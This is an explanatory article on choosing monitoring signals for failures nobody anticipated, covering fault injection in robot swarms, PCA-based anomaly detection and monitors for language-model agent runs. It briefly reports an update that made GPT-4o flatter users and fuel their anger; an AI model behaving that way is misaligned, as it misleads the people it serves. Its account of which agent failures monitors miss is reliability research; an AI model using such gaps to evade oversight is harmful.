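# Learning Which Signals to Monitor When the Failure Is Not Known in Advance

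## The problem of monitoring for failures nobody has described

Monitoring means observing a system while it runs to notice when it stops working as it should. In machine learning systems, a monitor usually captures a model's inputs and outputs, calculates metrics from them and looks for deviations from expected behaviour, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025).

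Engineers normally list in advance the things that can go wrong, pick a number that will reveal each one and set a limit on it. This works only for the failures on the list. But operating conditions change, an AI model can give different outputs for the same input, and people use products in ways that no test covered. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives reasons like these for measuring AI systems after release, and cites practitioners' complaint that it is often unclear what to monitor. A family of methods tries to solve this problem by learning from operational data which numbers to monitor.

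### A robot watched only by its speed

Suppose a warehouse robot fetches boxes and records its position ten times a second. The position record is a *signal*, meaning anything recorded about a running system that might carry information about its condition. All the signals the robot emits while it operates make up its *telemetry*. A program uses the positions to compute the robot's average speed over the last ten seconds. This average is a *metric*, a number computed from signals by a fixed rule.

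Suppose that during a month of normal driving the average stays between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second. That month of data is the *baseline*, the record of normal operation against which the monitor measures departures. The engineers choose a *threshold* of 0.6, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the average falls below it. It raises an alarm in 20 of 1,000 healthy shifts, so its *false alarm rate* is 2%. It raises an alarm in 45 of 50 shifts with a failing motor, so its *detection rate* is 90%. If the motor starts to fail at 10:00 and the alarm comes at 10:04, the *detection delay* is four minutes. A threshold of 0.75 would catch more failing motors and catch them sooner, but it would also raise more false alarms.

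If a warehouse robot's lifting mechanism jams, the robot still drives around at its normal speed but delivers nothing, so no threshold on speed will detect the fault. In *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution*, Lee and Hauert (2023) score how well each metric separates faulty simulated warehouse robots from normal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Speed scores 1.00 for a robot that cannot move and 0.02 for one that cannot lift boxes. The number of boxes delivered scores 0.72 for the robot that cannot lift. A team that had thought of jammed lifters would have counted deliveries from the start, but it is hard to know what to monitor when nobody has thought of the failure.

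### Three states of knowledge

Monitoring is easiest when engineers know both the failure and the metric that reveals it. A threshold on that metric is often enough. When it isn't, they can build a model of each fault. *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) describes monitoring systems that hold one model per faulty behaviour and track how closely each matches reality. Such systems have worked on mobile robots for sensor and actuator faults that their designers specified in advance.

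Sometimes people know the failure but have no metric for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it, and the trial with a small number of users lacked the signals to show it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

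A suitable approach in this situation is to gather or produce examples of the failure, then search for metrics that change when it occurs. Engineers can cause a known fault on purpose, which is called *fault injection*. Lee, Milner and Hauert (2022) did this for warehouse robots in *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*. For AI agents, researchers can train a detector on records of runs that people have already labelled as failed or successful.

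Monitoring is hardest when nobody knows the failure or the metric that would reveal it. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to its coding tool, Claude Code, to clear a model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The tool was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn of the session, and the model began to seem forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Even a long list of failure modes written in advance would probably not have included this one.

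Without examples of the failure, engineers can fit a model to healthy data and score new data by how badly they fit, which is called *one-class learning*. They can also look for behaviour that is more common in one group of systems or runs than in others, which is called *group comparison*, or search complaints, transcripts and old incident reports for signs of trouble. Once they find the failure, they can monitor for it in the ordinary way. OpenAI did this with sycophancy, which it began adding to its release evaluations after the withdrawal.

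### From signals to a verdict

All these methods follow roughly the same steps. Software turns the recorded signals into a much larger set of candidate metrics, such as averages, counts and rates of change over windows of different lengths. A selection step keeps the candidates that seem to carry information about failure. A monitor then tracks those metrics and raises an alarm or, when the evidence is weaker, proposes a case for review. Finally, a person looks at the case and decides whether anything went wrong.

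*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring 220 runs of an AI system that processes audit documents, on a synthetic testbed. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, which fixed rules sorted by severity, sending 243 to human investigators. Of these, 220 came from a single monitor that fired once in every run because the simulator had counted hidden Macintosh system files as documents. The rules had classed all 220 as critical. Only the other 23 could reflect a fault in the system itself, and sorting by severity could not separate them from the rest.

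Recording, the first step in the chain, sets a harder limit, because nobody can later discover a signal that the system never recorded. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) report results on both sides of that limit in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs for five tasks, along with checks meant to detect trouble, and then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. One program played Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. Its check confirmed that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers deployed the program in a version where divers swim away from the submarine, the submarine never reached a diver, so the check never applied and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

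Across the Seaquest programs, the agents' checks missed 52% of failures because they didn't use evidence that was already in the records. When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics of the recorded variables, the misses fell to 4%. In AppWorld, a task in which programs compile a daily report from several applications, a general-purpose monitor missed 61% of the failures. The changes affected formats, identities and nested structure that the monitor did not record, so no better selection from the same records would have caught them.

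When nobody can describe a failure in advance, there is a case for recording more than anyone currently has a use for. Software engineers call this goal observability. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a book chapter, defines it as a measure of how well people can understand any state a system gets into, however novel, without predicting in advance what they will need to look at. Broad recording has drawbacks, though. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted worried about users' privacy and about collecting logs from systems spread over many machines.

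### Unusual is not the same as bad

Much of what a monitor can find without a description of failure is merely unusual. People who study particular machines distinguish unusual behaviour from failure. For drones, *UAV-SEAD* (2026) distinguishes between a fault (a defect in some property of the system), an anomaly (a deviation from expected behaviour) and a failure (the resulting loss of function). *BSODiag* (2025) makes a similar distinction between anomaly and failure for cloud servers. Both papers add that an anomaly need not lead to a failure.

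An anomaly can be a useful warning of a failure. In the test system of *An Availability Management Framework for Microservice-Based Safety-Critical CIoT Systems* (2026), heavy load on memory and processor counts as an anomaly, and memory use beyond the limit counts as a failure because it interrupts the service. If the monitor detects the heavy load and the system switches over in time, it may avoid the interruption.

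In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, anomalies were very often harmless. Their general-purpose monitor learned the usual ranges of various statistics from 20 normal runs of each program. In three of the five tasks, it missed few failures (5%, 18% and 0%) and raised alarms on at most 3% of runs in an unchanged environment. But when the environment changed and the program coped, the monitor raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on the task. Its false alarm rate therefore depended heavily on whether the healthy runs included those in changed environments.

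The opposite error, a failure that looks ordinary, is more worrying because nothing draws attention to it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that when an AI agent leaves out a step it should have taken, the shape of the run barely changes, since what remains is ordinary text and tool use. One failure can also mask another. In the audit system that Boston and colleagues monitored, one component treated every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 findings in every run. When the researchers planted errors in the documents of 100 fictional companies, the monitors' output was no different from their output on clean runs for the same companies.

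Neither property implies the other because software can work out how rare something is from the records alone, while whether it is bad depends on what the system is for. The information needed to judge that has to come from outside the records, from a specification, a count of successes, a customer or a reviewer. Such information is very useful where it exists. Cao and colleagues also tried a one-line rule that raised an alarm when a program's success count fell below half its usual level. In the same three tasks, the rule missed 7% to 9% of the failures and raised alarms in at most 11% of the cases in which the program still worked. But the rule needs a success count, and an AppWorld program cannot observe whether its report is correct. Many deployed systems also cannot observe whether their results are correct.

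### What stands in for a description of failure

Any monitor flags some possible records and lets others through, so one can always imagine a failure that produces only records it lets through. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives this intuition formal support. It examines whether an algorithm can learn to detect data unlike anything in its training set, whatever form the new data take, and proves that no guarantee holds for all distributions of data. Success depends on conditions that the distributions must meet.

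A method that works without a description of the failure has to rely on an assumption instead. Most work in this field is based on four such assumptions, each of which can be false.

Fault injection rests on the assumption that deliberate faults resemble real ones. Lee and Hauert injected one type of fault per simulation, present from start to finish, and they acknowledge that real faults may occur together. The choice of faults can also make a monitor look better than it is. In Seaquest, the agents' checks missed 39% of the failures caused by changes the researchers had devised, and 59% of those caused by changes from isolated AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results. The gap is in the expected direction, but its exact size means little because a handful of changes caused most of the Seaquest failures.

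One-class learning needs enough healthy data, and the data must be free of failures. In Craftax, a survival game with no fixed course, the general-purpose monitor of Cao and colleagues raised alarms on 68% of the days when nothing had changed, presumably because 20 normal runs were too few to show how much normal play varies. Contaminated data cause missed failures instead. The audit system treated every document as an invoice in its early runs, so a monitor that used those runs as a baseline would have accepted this defect as normal. A rule about correct extraction exposed the defect, which no comparison with earlier runs could have done.

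Group comparison assumes that failures are unevenly spread across a population. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool for reviewing the actions of AI agents, relies on the observation that misbehaviour tends to differ between models and between tests. Comparing the robots in a warehouse fleet can reveal that one has a jammed lifter. If a software update jams every lifter overnight, no robot stands out from the others.

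The remaining assumption is that failures leave traces in how people react or in records of past incidents. It held for the Claude Code bug. Anthropic says that users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples, although its engineers at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The assumption failed for OpenAI's sycophantic update. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model, so a search for complaints would probably have found very little. Their approval was also the main reason OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts.

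## Injecting faults to see which metrics respond

A team that can name several faults may still not know which metrics would reveal them. It can find out by causing each fault on purpose, recording the signals, and keeping the metrics that differ most between faulty and healthy machines. In *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, Lee, Milner and Hauert developed this approach for swarms, which are groups of simple robots that each act on what they sense nearby. They wanted each robot to detect its own faults, so they considered only metrics that a robot can measure on board.

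### From candidate metrics to a ranking

Lee and Hauert reprint the main results and describe a simulated warehouse five metres square. Ten robots wander at random, pick up boxes and carry them to a drop-off strip along one wall. Each robot has four cameras around its edge that recognise objects up to a metre away, an upward-facing camera for positioning itself under a box, and infrared lasers for avoiding collisions.

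The method starts with a list of candidate metrics, 15 in the published results. Three describe the robot: its speed, the number of boxes it has delivered and its state (searching or carrying). The other 12 describe its surroundings, with three each for robots, boxes, walls and objects of any kind: the number within range, the distance to the nearest one and how fast the identity of the nearest one changes.

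The researchers then inject faults. The published results cover six: top speed cut to 0%, 10% or 50% of normal, inability to lift boxes, inability to put them down, and failure of all four edge cameras. For each fault, the researchers use the Mann-Whitney U test to compare each metric's values in faulty robots with its values in normal ones.

This test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other. Suppose four healthy robots deliver 2, 4, 5 and 6 boxes in an hour, and three faulty robots deliver 0, 2 and 3. Of the 12 pairs, the healthy robot delivers more in ten, the faulty robot delivers more in one, and one is a tie. U is the number of pairs in which the healthy robot delivers more, with a tie counting as half, so here it is 10.5. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives 0.875, which is the probability that a randomly chosen healthy robot delivers more than a randomly chosen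 faulty one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. Both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation, in opposite directions.

Lee and Hauert call their scores "discriminatory power" and give the range, 0 to 1, but no formula. The scores cannot simply be U divided by the number of pairs, because a metric that a fault leaves unchanged would then score about 0.5, and many of the published scores are close to 0. The likeliest formula is

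discriminatory power = 2 × | U / (n₁ × n₂) − 0.5 |

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. In the example it gives 0.75. Lee and Hauert also use the same statistical method to measure whether a response to a fault helps the swarm, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. That is the range the formula would have without the doubling and with the sign kept, which supports this reading.

A score of this kind is an *effect size*, a measure of how large a difference is. The test also produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the fault had no effect on the metric. P-values are a poor basis for ranking metrics because even a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough sample, and a simulator can produce very large samples. Effect size does not tend to grow with the sample. Because U depends only on the order of the values, scores can be compared across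 metrics with different units, such as metres and boxes, and a single extreme reading hardly affects them.

U can miss some faults. If a faulty robot moves too fast half the time and too slowly the other half, its speed is the higher value in about half the pairs, so speed scores close to 0. The variability of speed would expose the fault, but only if someone thought to include it as a separate candidate metric.

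### Reading the published scores

Six of the 15 metrics are enough to show the main patterns.

| Fault | Speed | Boxes delivered | Robot state | Objects in range | Distance to nearest wall | Boxes in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cut to 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Speed cut to 10% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Speed cut to 50% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
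| Cannot lift boxes | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Cannot deposit boxes | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Edge cameras fail | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Speed identifies a stopped robot perfectly but is useless for detecting a camera failure, for which the number of objects in range scores 0.91. None of the three metrics about nearby boxes scores above 0.10 for any fault, even though an engineer might well have chosen to monitor how many boxes a robot can see, since the task is to find them.

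Deliveries score only 0.72 for a robot that can never deliver anything. If the formula above is right, this is because some healthy robots had also delivered nothing when they were observed. The faulty robot ties with those and loses every other pair, so the score equals the share of healthy observations with at least one delivery, and about 28% had none. Counting for longer would probably separate the groups better, but it would delay the alarm.

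Lee and Hauert call a fault's pattern of high and low scores its "signature". Signatures can help with diagnosis as well as detection. Robots that cannot lift and robots that cannot deposit both stand out by their deliveries, but the robot's state scores 0.24 for the first fault and 0.60 for the second, presumably because a robot that cannot put its box down stays in the carrying state. *ORCA* (2026), a system for repairing faults in online services, uses a similar idea. It summarises the differences between telemetry from a failure and reference telemetry as a "fault signature", then uses it to score the places in the code or configuration where the fault might be. ORCA starts from a failure that has already happened, whereas fault injection can produce signatures in advance.

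The camera failure scores 0.01 on deliveries, so in this task a robot with blind edge cameras delivered about as many boxes as a healthy one. Yet the failure's signature is among the clearest of the six. A high score therefore shows that a metric responds to a fault, not how much harm the fault does.

Partial faults are much harder to detect. For a robot at half speed, the best of the 15 metrics is how often a different wall becomes the nearest, and it scores only 0.19. If the score uses the likely formula, a healthy robot and a slow one fall in the expected order in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Any threshold that caught most of the slow robots would also flag a large share of the healthy ones.

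In this warehouse, failing to detect those robots might not matter much. Lee and Hauert tried six responses to faulty robots, including removing them, and all six made the swarm perform worse when the faulty robots ran at half speed and could still deliver boxes, with scores from −0.22 to −0.32. But they also cite earlier work in which partial failures impaired a swarm whose robots had to move together towards a target, so nobody can assume that a fault too weak to detect is harmless.

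### Duplicates and chance findings

Choosing the highest-scoring metrics from the list can give a team redundant information. The top five for a camera failure, with scores from 0.73 to 0.91, all describe the robot's surroundings. Walls in range and objects in range are especially similar, because the second count includes the first. Monitoring all five would add overhead but little information.

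Singal, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Criticality Identification for Cloud Microservices*, address this problem for applications made of many small services, which can emit thousands of metrics. They use two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of a metric measures how unpredictable its value is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each value and the sum runs over all values. A metric that never changes has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally likely to be high or low has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* of two metrics measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0 if they are independent and high if they are near copies.

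Singal and colleagues' algorithm discards metrics with zero entropy, then considers the rest from highest entropy to lowest. It keeps a metric unless its mutual information with one already kept exceeds a limit. The limit is higher for services that requests rarely reach, so that metrics relevant to rare faults are more likely to be kept. They prove that finding the best subset is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, so they use an approximation.

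The method has the advantage of needing no examples of faults, but entropy measures variation, which need not be related to failure. For example, a count of corrupted records that stays at zero throughout healthy operation has zero entropy, so if the data used for selection contain no corruption, the algorithm discards the one metric that would have revealed it. Fault injection shows which metrics respond to faults, so it makes sense to rank metrics by effect size first and then use mutual information to remove duplicates.

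Even then, a duplicate metric can be worth keeping. *FC-ADL* (2025), a method for detecting faults in similar applications, addresses cases where two services stop communicating but the metrics of each change too little to cross a threshold. A test that checks each metric separately will probably miss this fault, because it lies in the relation between them. If the selection step has dropped one of two closely related metrics, there is no way to notice that they have stopped moving together. One remedy is to add relations between metrics to the list of candidates, such as the correlation between two services' traffic over the last ten minutes.

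Screening many metrics also produces some findings by chance. Fifteen metrics and six faults make 90 comparisons. Even if no fault affected any metric, about four or five comparisons would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Large effect sizes can also arise by chance when samples are small. With four healthy robots and three faulty ones, as in the example above, there are 35 ways to order the two groups, and two of them separate the groups perfectly. About 57 of every 1,000 irrelevant metrics would therefore score 1.00.

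Larger samples help if the added readings are largely independent. A robot's speed at one moment is close to its speed a tenth of a second later, so 10,000 readings from one run contain much less evidence than 10,000 separate runs. Statistical corrections for many tests also exist, but a simulator allows a simpler safeguard, which is to choose the metrics on one set of runs and score them again on new ones. Most metrics that did well by luck will then drop out, and the rest will have more accurate scores, because the highest scores in any screening tend to be partly luck.

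### Letting a classifier combine the measurements

After the metrics are ranked, someone still has to decide how to combine the chosen ones and where to set the thresholds. In *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024) use machine learning for most of this. They simulated 20 small two-wheeled robots that gathered together, spread out, moved in formation or headed for a beacon in a walled arena. Each robot judged whether its neighbours were faulty, and then the group voted. The researchers injected seven faults. Three stopped the left wheel, the right wheel or both. Three made the proximity sensors always report an obstacle, never report one or give random readings. The last added large errors to the sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots.

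Carminati and colleagues used an earlier swarm detector, based on a cross-regulation model, for comparison. It relies on six yes-or-no features with hand-set thresholds, such as whether a robot has had a neighbour within 15 centimetres for most of the last ten seconds. They trained classifiers on the same six features and, separately, on five numbers close to the raw measurements: the two wheel speeds, the distance to the nearest neighbour, the average distance to all neighbours, and the distance travelled in the last ten seconds.

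The researchers tried two kinds of classifier. *Logistic regression* turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the robot is faulty. *Gradient-boosted trees* are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Both learn from examples labelled faulty or healthy, which are easy to obtain when researchers cause the faults themselves.

The researchers tested seven faults in each of four behaviours, running each of the 28 combinations 30 times for ten simulated minutes with a single faulty robot. They scored the detectors on a measure that combined the detection rate with the share of alarms that were correct, giving more weight to the detection rate. Classifiers using the six hand-made features scored significantly higher than the earlier detector in 17 combinations, and classifiers using the near-raw numbers did so in 20.

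The classifiers in the first comparison had the same features as the earlier detector, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled faults. The two sets of features usually led to similar results, but where they differed greatly, the near-raw numbers always did better. For instance, when the robots were gathering, a robot whose proximity sensors never reported an obstacle failed to keep its distance from the others. The hand-made feature records only whether a neighbour is within 15 centimetres, which is true both of a robot at a safe distance and of one in a collision, so it does not distinguish the two.

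Some faults were missed by all three detectors. Robots that are spreading out do not use the sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots, so breaking it does not change how they move. No movement metric can reveal such a fault until the robot switches to a task that needs the sensor.

In further simulations, each robot's chance of being faulty ranged from 10% to 90%. The classifiers' average performance stayed much the same, except that it was better at 10% when the robots were spreading out. This is an advantage over looking for robots that behave differently from the rest, which becomes difficult when most of the swarm is faulty. Carminati and colleagues caution that their robots' behaviours are simpler than many real applications require and that simulation results may not transfer to real robots.

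### The catalogue is still a list

The main objection to fault injection is that people can only inject faults they foresee, so the method may not help with unexpected failures. Carminati and colleagues, for example, do not describe any trial with a type of fault missing from the training data.

The fault catalogues used in swarm research have gaps. O'Keeffe (2025) points out in *Anticipating Degradation* that earlier work concentrated on sudden electromechanical faults, although many faults develop gradually. *Proactive–reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) studies faults that come and go, and notes that swarm studies usually deal with permanent ones.

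Such gaps matter because timing affects the scores. If a robot's edge cameras fail only a tenth of the time, nine tenths of its readings come from normal operation. Under the likely formula, the score for objects in range then falls to a tenth of its value, from 0.91 to about 0.09. A gradual fault causes a similar problem early on, when a robot with a worn motor may look much like one running at half speed.

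A metric can respond to faults that nobody injected. A dead motor, a flat battery and a wheel caught on a cable have different causes, but they all stop the robot, so measuring its speed would detect all three. A robot may misbehave in far fewer ways than there are causes. If so, a modest catalogue of injected faults could lead to metrics that cover a much wider range of faults.

Engineers can check this with a *leave-one-fault-out test*. They remove one fault from the catalogue, choose the metrics and set the thresholds using only the others, and then measure how often the monitor detects the missing fault at a fixed false alarm rate. They repeat this for every fault, and compare each detection rate with that of a monitor built with the full catalogue to see how much worse detection is when that fault was not foreseen.

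The published scores are enough to run a rough version of the first half of this test, choosing the metrics. Suppose we keep the highest-scoring metric for each injected fault, or both if two tie.

| Fault left out | Best score among metrics chosen with all six faults | Best score among metrics chosen without this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cut to 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Speed cut to 10% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
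| Speed cut to 50% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Cannot lift boxes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cannot deposit boxes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Edge cameras fail | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Encouragingly, even the camera failure, which has little in common with the other faults, would show up at 0.87, because the rule would choose distance to the nearest object based on the fault that slows the robot to 10% speed. The largest loss is for the stopped robot, because the rule would never have selected speed, which is not the best metric for any other fault.

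But the result overstates how well the method works, because the catalogue contains closely related faults. Leaving out the robot that cannot lift makes no difference as long as the robot that cannot deposit remains, since deliveries reveal both faults. If both are left out, deliveries stay on the list only because they tie with the distance to the nearest object, at 0.61, for the robot at 10% speed. If deliveries had scored slightly lower there, the best score for a robot that cannot lift would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.07. A stricter test would leave out whole groups of related faults at once.

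Every version of the test is limited to the candidate metrics. None of the 15 metrics measures temperature, for example, so an overheating battery would go undetected until it affected the robot's movement or work. The test also cannot establish that the injected faults resemble natural ones, a doubt that applies equally to failures injected into language-model agents.

A monitor can also track a metric that responds to an unforeseen fault and still fail to raise an alarm. For example, a classifier trained on camera failures might learn that a very low object count indicates a fault. If a different fault made a robot report far too many objects, the count would change sharply, but the classifier could classify the robot as unusually healthy. A team can avoid this by using injected faults only to choose the metrics, then setting upper and lower limits from healthy data.

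## Learning healthy operation and flagging departures from it

Limits learned from healthy data one metric at a time miss faults that appear only in the relationships between metrics. One-class learning can catch such faults if its model covers many metrics at once.

### How healthy metrics move together

Suppose a warehouse robot records how fast its wheels turn and how fast it moves across the floor. In healthy driving the two speeds rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. To put the two speeds on the same scale, engineers *standardise* each one by subtracting its healthy average and dividing by its healthy standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. A value of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above average.

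Now the robot drives onto spilled oil, and its wheels turn fast while it moves slowly. Its wheel speed reads 1.5 and its ground speed −1.5. Each value is unremarkable on its own, since about 13% of healthy readings would be at least that far from average if they followed a normal distribution. But the difference between them is 3, and in healthy data that difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. The difference is therefore about 9.5 standard deviations from its average.

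An engineer might think to check the difference between two metrics, but 40 metrics can be combined in far too many ways to check by hand. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) searches these combinations automatically. It finds the direction in which healthy data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation among those at right angles to the first, and so on. For the robot, the first direction is both speeds rising together, with a variance of 1.95. The second is the difference between the speeds, with a variance of 0.05 (half the variance given above, because PCA scales each direction to length one).

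The monitor keeps the directions with the most variance, here just the first, and computes two numbers for each new reading. Hotelling's T² measures how far the reading lies along the kept directions, relative to healthy variation:

T² = Σ tᵢ² / λᵢ

where tᵢ is the reading's position along direction i and λᵢ is the healthy variance in that direction. The squared residual, Q, measures what the kept directions fail to explain:

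Q = Σ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the standardised value of metric j and ẑⱼ is the value reconstructed from the kept directions alone.

For the slipping robot, the position along the first direction is 0, so T² is 0 and the reconstruction is 0 for both metrics. Q is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, which is 90 times its healthy average of 0.05. A robot driving unusually fast, with both metrics at 3, has a T² of 9.2, compared with a healthy average of 1, and a Q of 0. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) explains that T² tracks familiar kinds of variation, while Q detects novel events that break the learned correlations. Q is often more useful for failures that nobody has described.

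The chemical industry has used PCA in this way for decades. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) apply it to a simulated plant with 42 metrics, using 3,040 readings from normal operation. They keep 23 directions, which account for 95.6% of the variance. Q covers the other 19, in which a healthy plant hardly varies.

Fault detection depends heavily on the baseline and the signals, as two of their choices show. Their baseline included runs at 70% and 85% of full production, and runs with disturbances such as warmer cooling water, so that the model would treat these conditions as normal. They also included the outputs of the plant's eight automatic controllers among the signals, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller opens a valve wider to hold a temperature steady, the fault shows up in the controller's output instead of the temperature.

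### From an alarm to a signal worth watching

A high Q shows that something is wrong with the pattern, but an operator also needs to know which metric to check. Q is a sum with one term per metric, so each term can serve as that metric's *contribution*. A popular rule, described in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022), assigns the fault to the metric with the largest contribution.

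The rule needs more than two metrics, because with two metrics and one kept direction the contributions always tie, as they do in the example above at 2.25 each. Suppose the robot records its left wheel speed, right wheel speed and ground speed, and each pair has a correlation of 0.95. In the first direction, all three now rise together, so the model reconstructs every metric as the average of the three.

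| Metric | Reading | Reconstruction | Residual | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left wheel speed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right wheel speed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ground speed | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

Ground speed accounts for two thirds of the total. An operator who investigates it might find the oil and realise that wheels can slip. The team can then define a new metric, wheel speed minus ground speed, and monitor it on every robot. Nobody had to list slipping as a possible failure beforehand, because the three speeds agree in the healthy data and the contributions showed which one no longer agreed with the others.

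The table also shows a weakness of the method. Each wheel contributes 1.0, about 30 times its healthy average, although both wheel readings are accurate. The low ground speed has lowered the reconstruction from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes the wheels look too fast. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues analyse this effect, called smearing, in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*. They note that contribution plots are popular because they require no earlier data about the fault, but that smearing can highlight unaffected metrics and obscure faulty ones.

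Even a correct contribution identifies a metric but not the cause. The table would be exactly the same if the wheels gripped perfectly and the position sensor was broken, so somebody still has to inspect the robot.

### Small, lasting shifts in a robot swarm

T² and Q are calculated from each reading separately, so a fault that shifts the metrics slightly but permanently may never push either one past its limit. Khaldi, Harrou and colleagues worked on this problem in 2017 with a simulated swarm of foot-bots, small wheeled robots that had to arrange themselves in a circle. They fitted a PCA model to the robots' relative positions during normal operation. They then applied two charts from industrial quality control that accumulate evidence over time: a moving average that gives recent readings more weight, and CUSUM, a running total of small deviations.

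The researchers tested the method on four kinds of fault: abrupt faults, gradual drifts, random walks and complete stops. *One bad apple can spoil a robot swarm*, an article from KAUST, the university of two of the researchers, reports a significant improvement over existing approaches for all four. It adds that the method needs no mathematical model of the swarm, which can be hard to derive, and does not rely on data sent by individual robots, which may stop arriving when a robot fails.

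Unlike the faults injected in the warehouse robot experiments, these faults were used only to test the monitor, not to fit it. The evidence comes entirely from simulation, though, and the task suits the method because robots forming a circle have a well-defined pattern of relative positions. The positions of robots wandering around a warehouse vary much more, so a fault would have to be larger to stand out.

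### Predicting an agent's next step

A step that is normal early in a language-model agent's run may be strange later. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) therefore uses a model that predicts the next step from the previous ones and treats a large prediction error as a sign of trouble.

After each step, the basic version of the monitor records 43 numbers in three channels. The text channel has 32, which a fixed rule computes from the three-character sequences in the agent's output, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The uncertainty channel has four, which summarise the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. The action channel has seven, which cover the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

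For each channel, Dubey makes the predictions with an *echo-state network*:

hₜ = (1 − α) hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A [hₜ ; xₜ ; 1]

Here xₜ holds the channel's numbers at step t, and hₜ is a longer list of numbers that acts as a fading memory of the run so far. The constant α controls how quickly the memory changes. The matrices W and V are random and fixed. Only A, which turns the memory and the current step into a prediction, is learned. Dubey fits it to healthy runs with a form of linear regression, which takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

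The monitor divides each prediction error by the usual size of that error in healthy runs and squares the result. The largest squared value in a channel is that channel's *surprise*, which the monitor averages over several networks with different random matrices. A CUSUM then adds up each channel's surprise over time, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three totals passes a threshold. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of separate healthy runs, such as 5%, would trigger an alarm.

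Using the highest total matters because the channels differ in size. Suppose the four uncertainty numbers show ten times their usual squared error and the other 39 are normal. An average over all 43 would rise to only 1.8 times its usual level, and the increase would probably be missed. When Dubey gave the conventional network the same alarm rule in a study with artificial telemetry, it outperformed the echo-state network. The way of combining channels therefore accounted for most of the advantage, and the echo-state network mainly saved computing time.

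The alarm comes from a particular channel, which gives a reviewer a hint about the cause. This hint is much vaguer than a PCA contribution. A surprise in one of the 32 text numbers shows that the text was unusual, but those numbers have no meaning that a person could turn into a new metric.

### Detection depends on what the failure changes

Dubey collected 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets, using three agent frameworks, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey says in the introduction that 770 of the runs involved real tools, but later says that all of them did. In most experiments, Dubey injected a failure at a known step. The main monitor's detection rates varied widely across nine of the datasets.

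| Injected failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors multiply | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Agent abruptly changes goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

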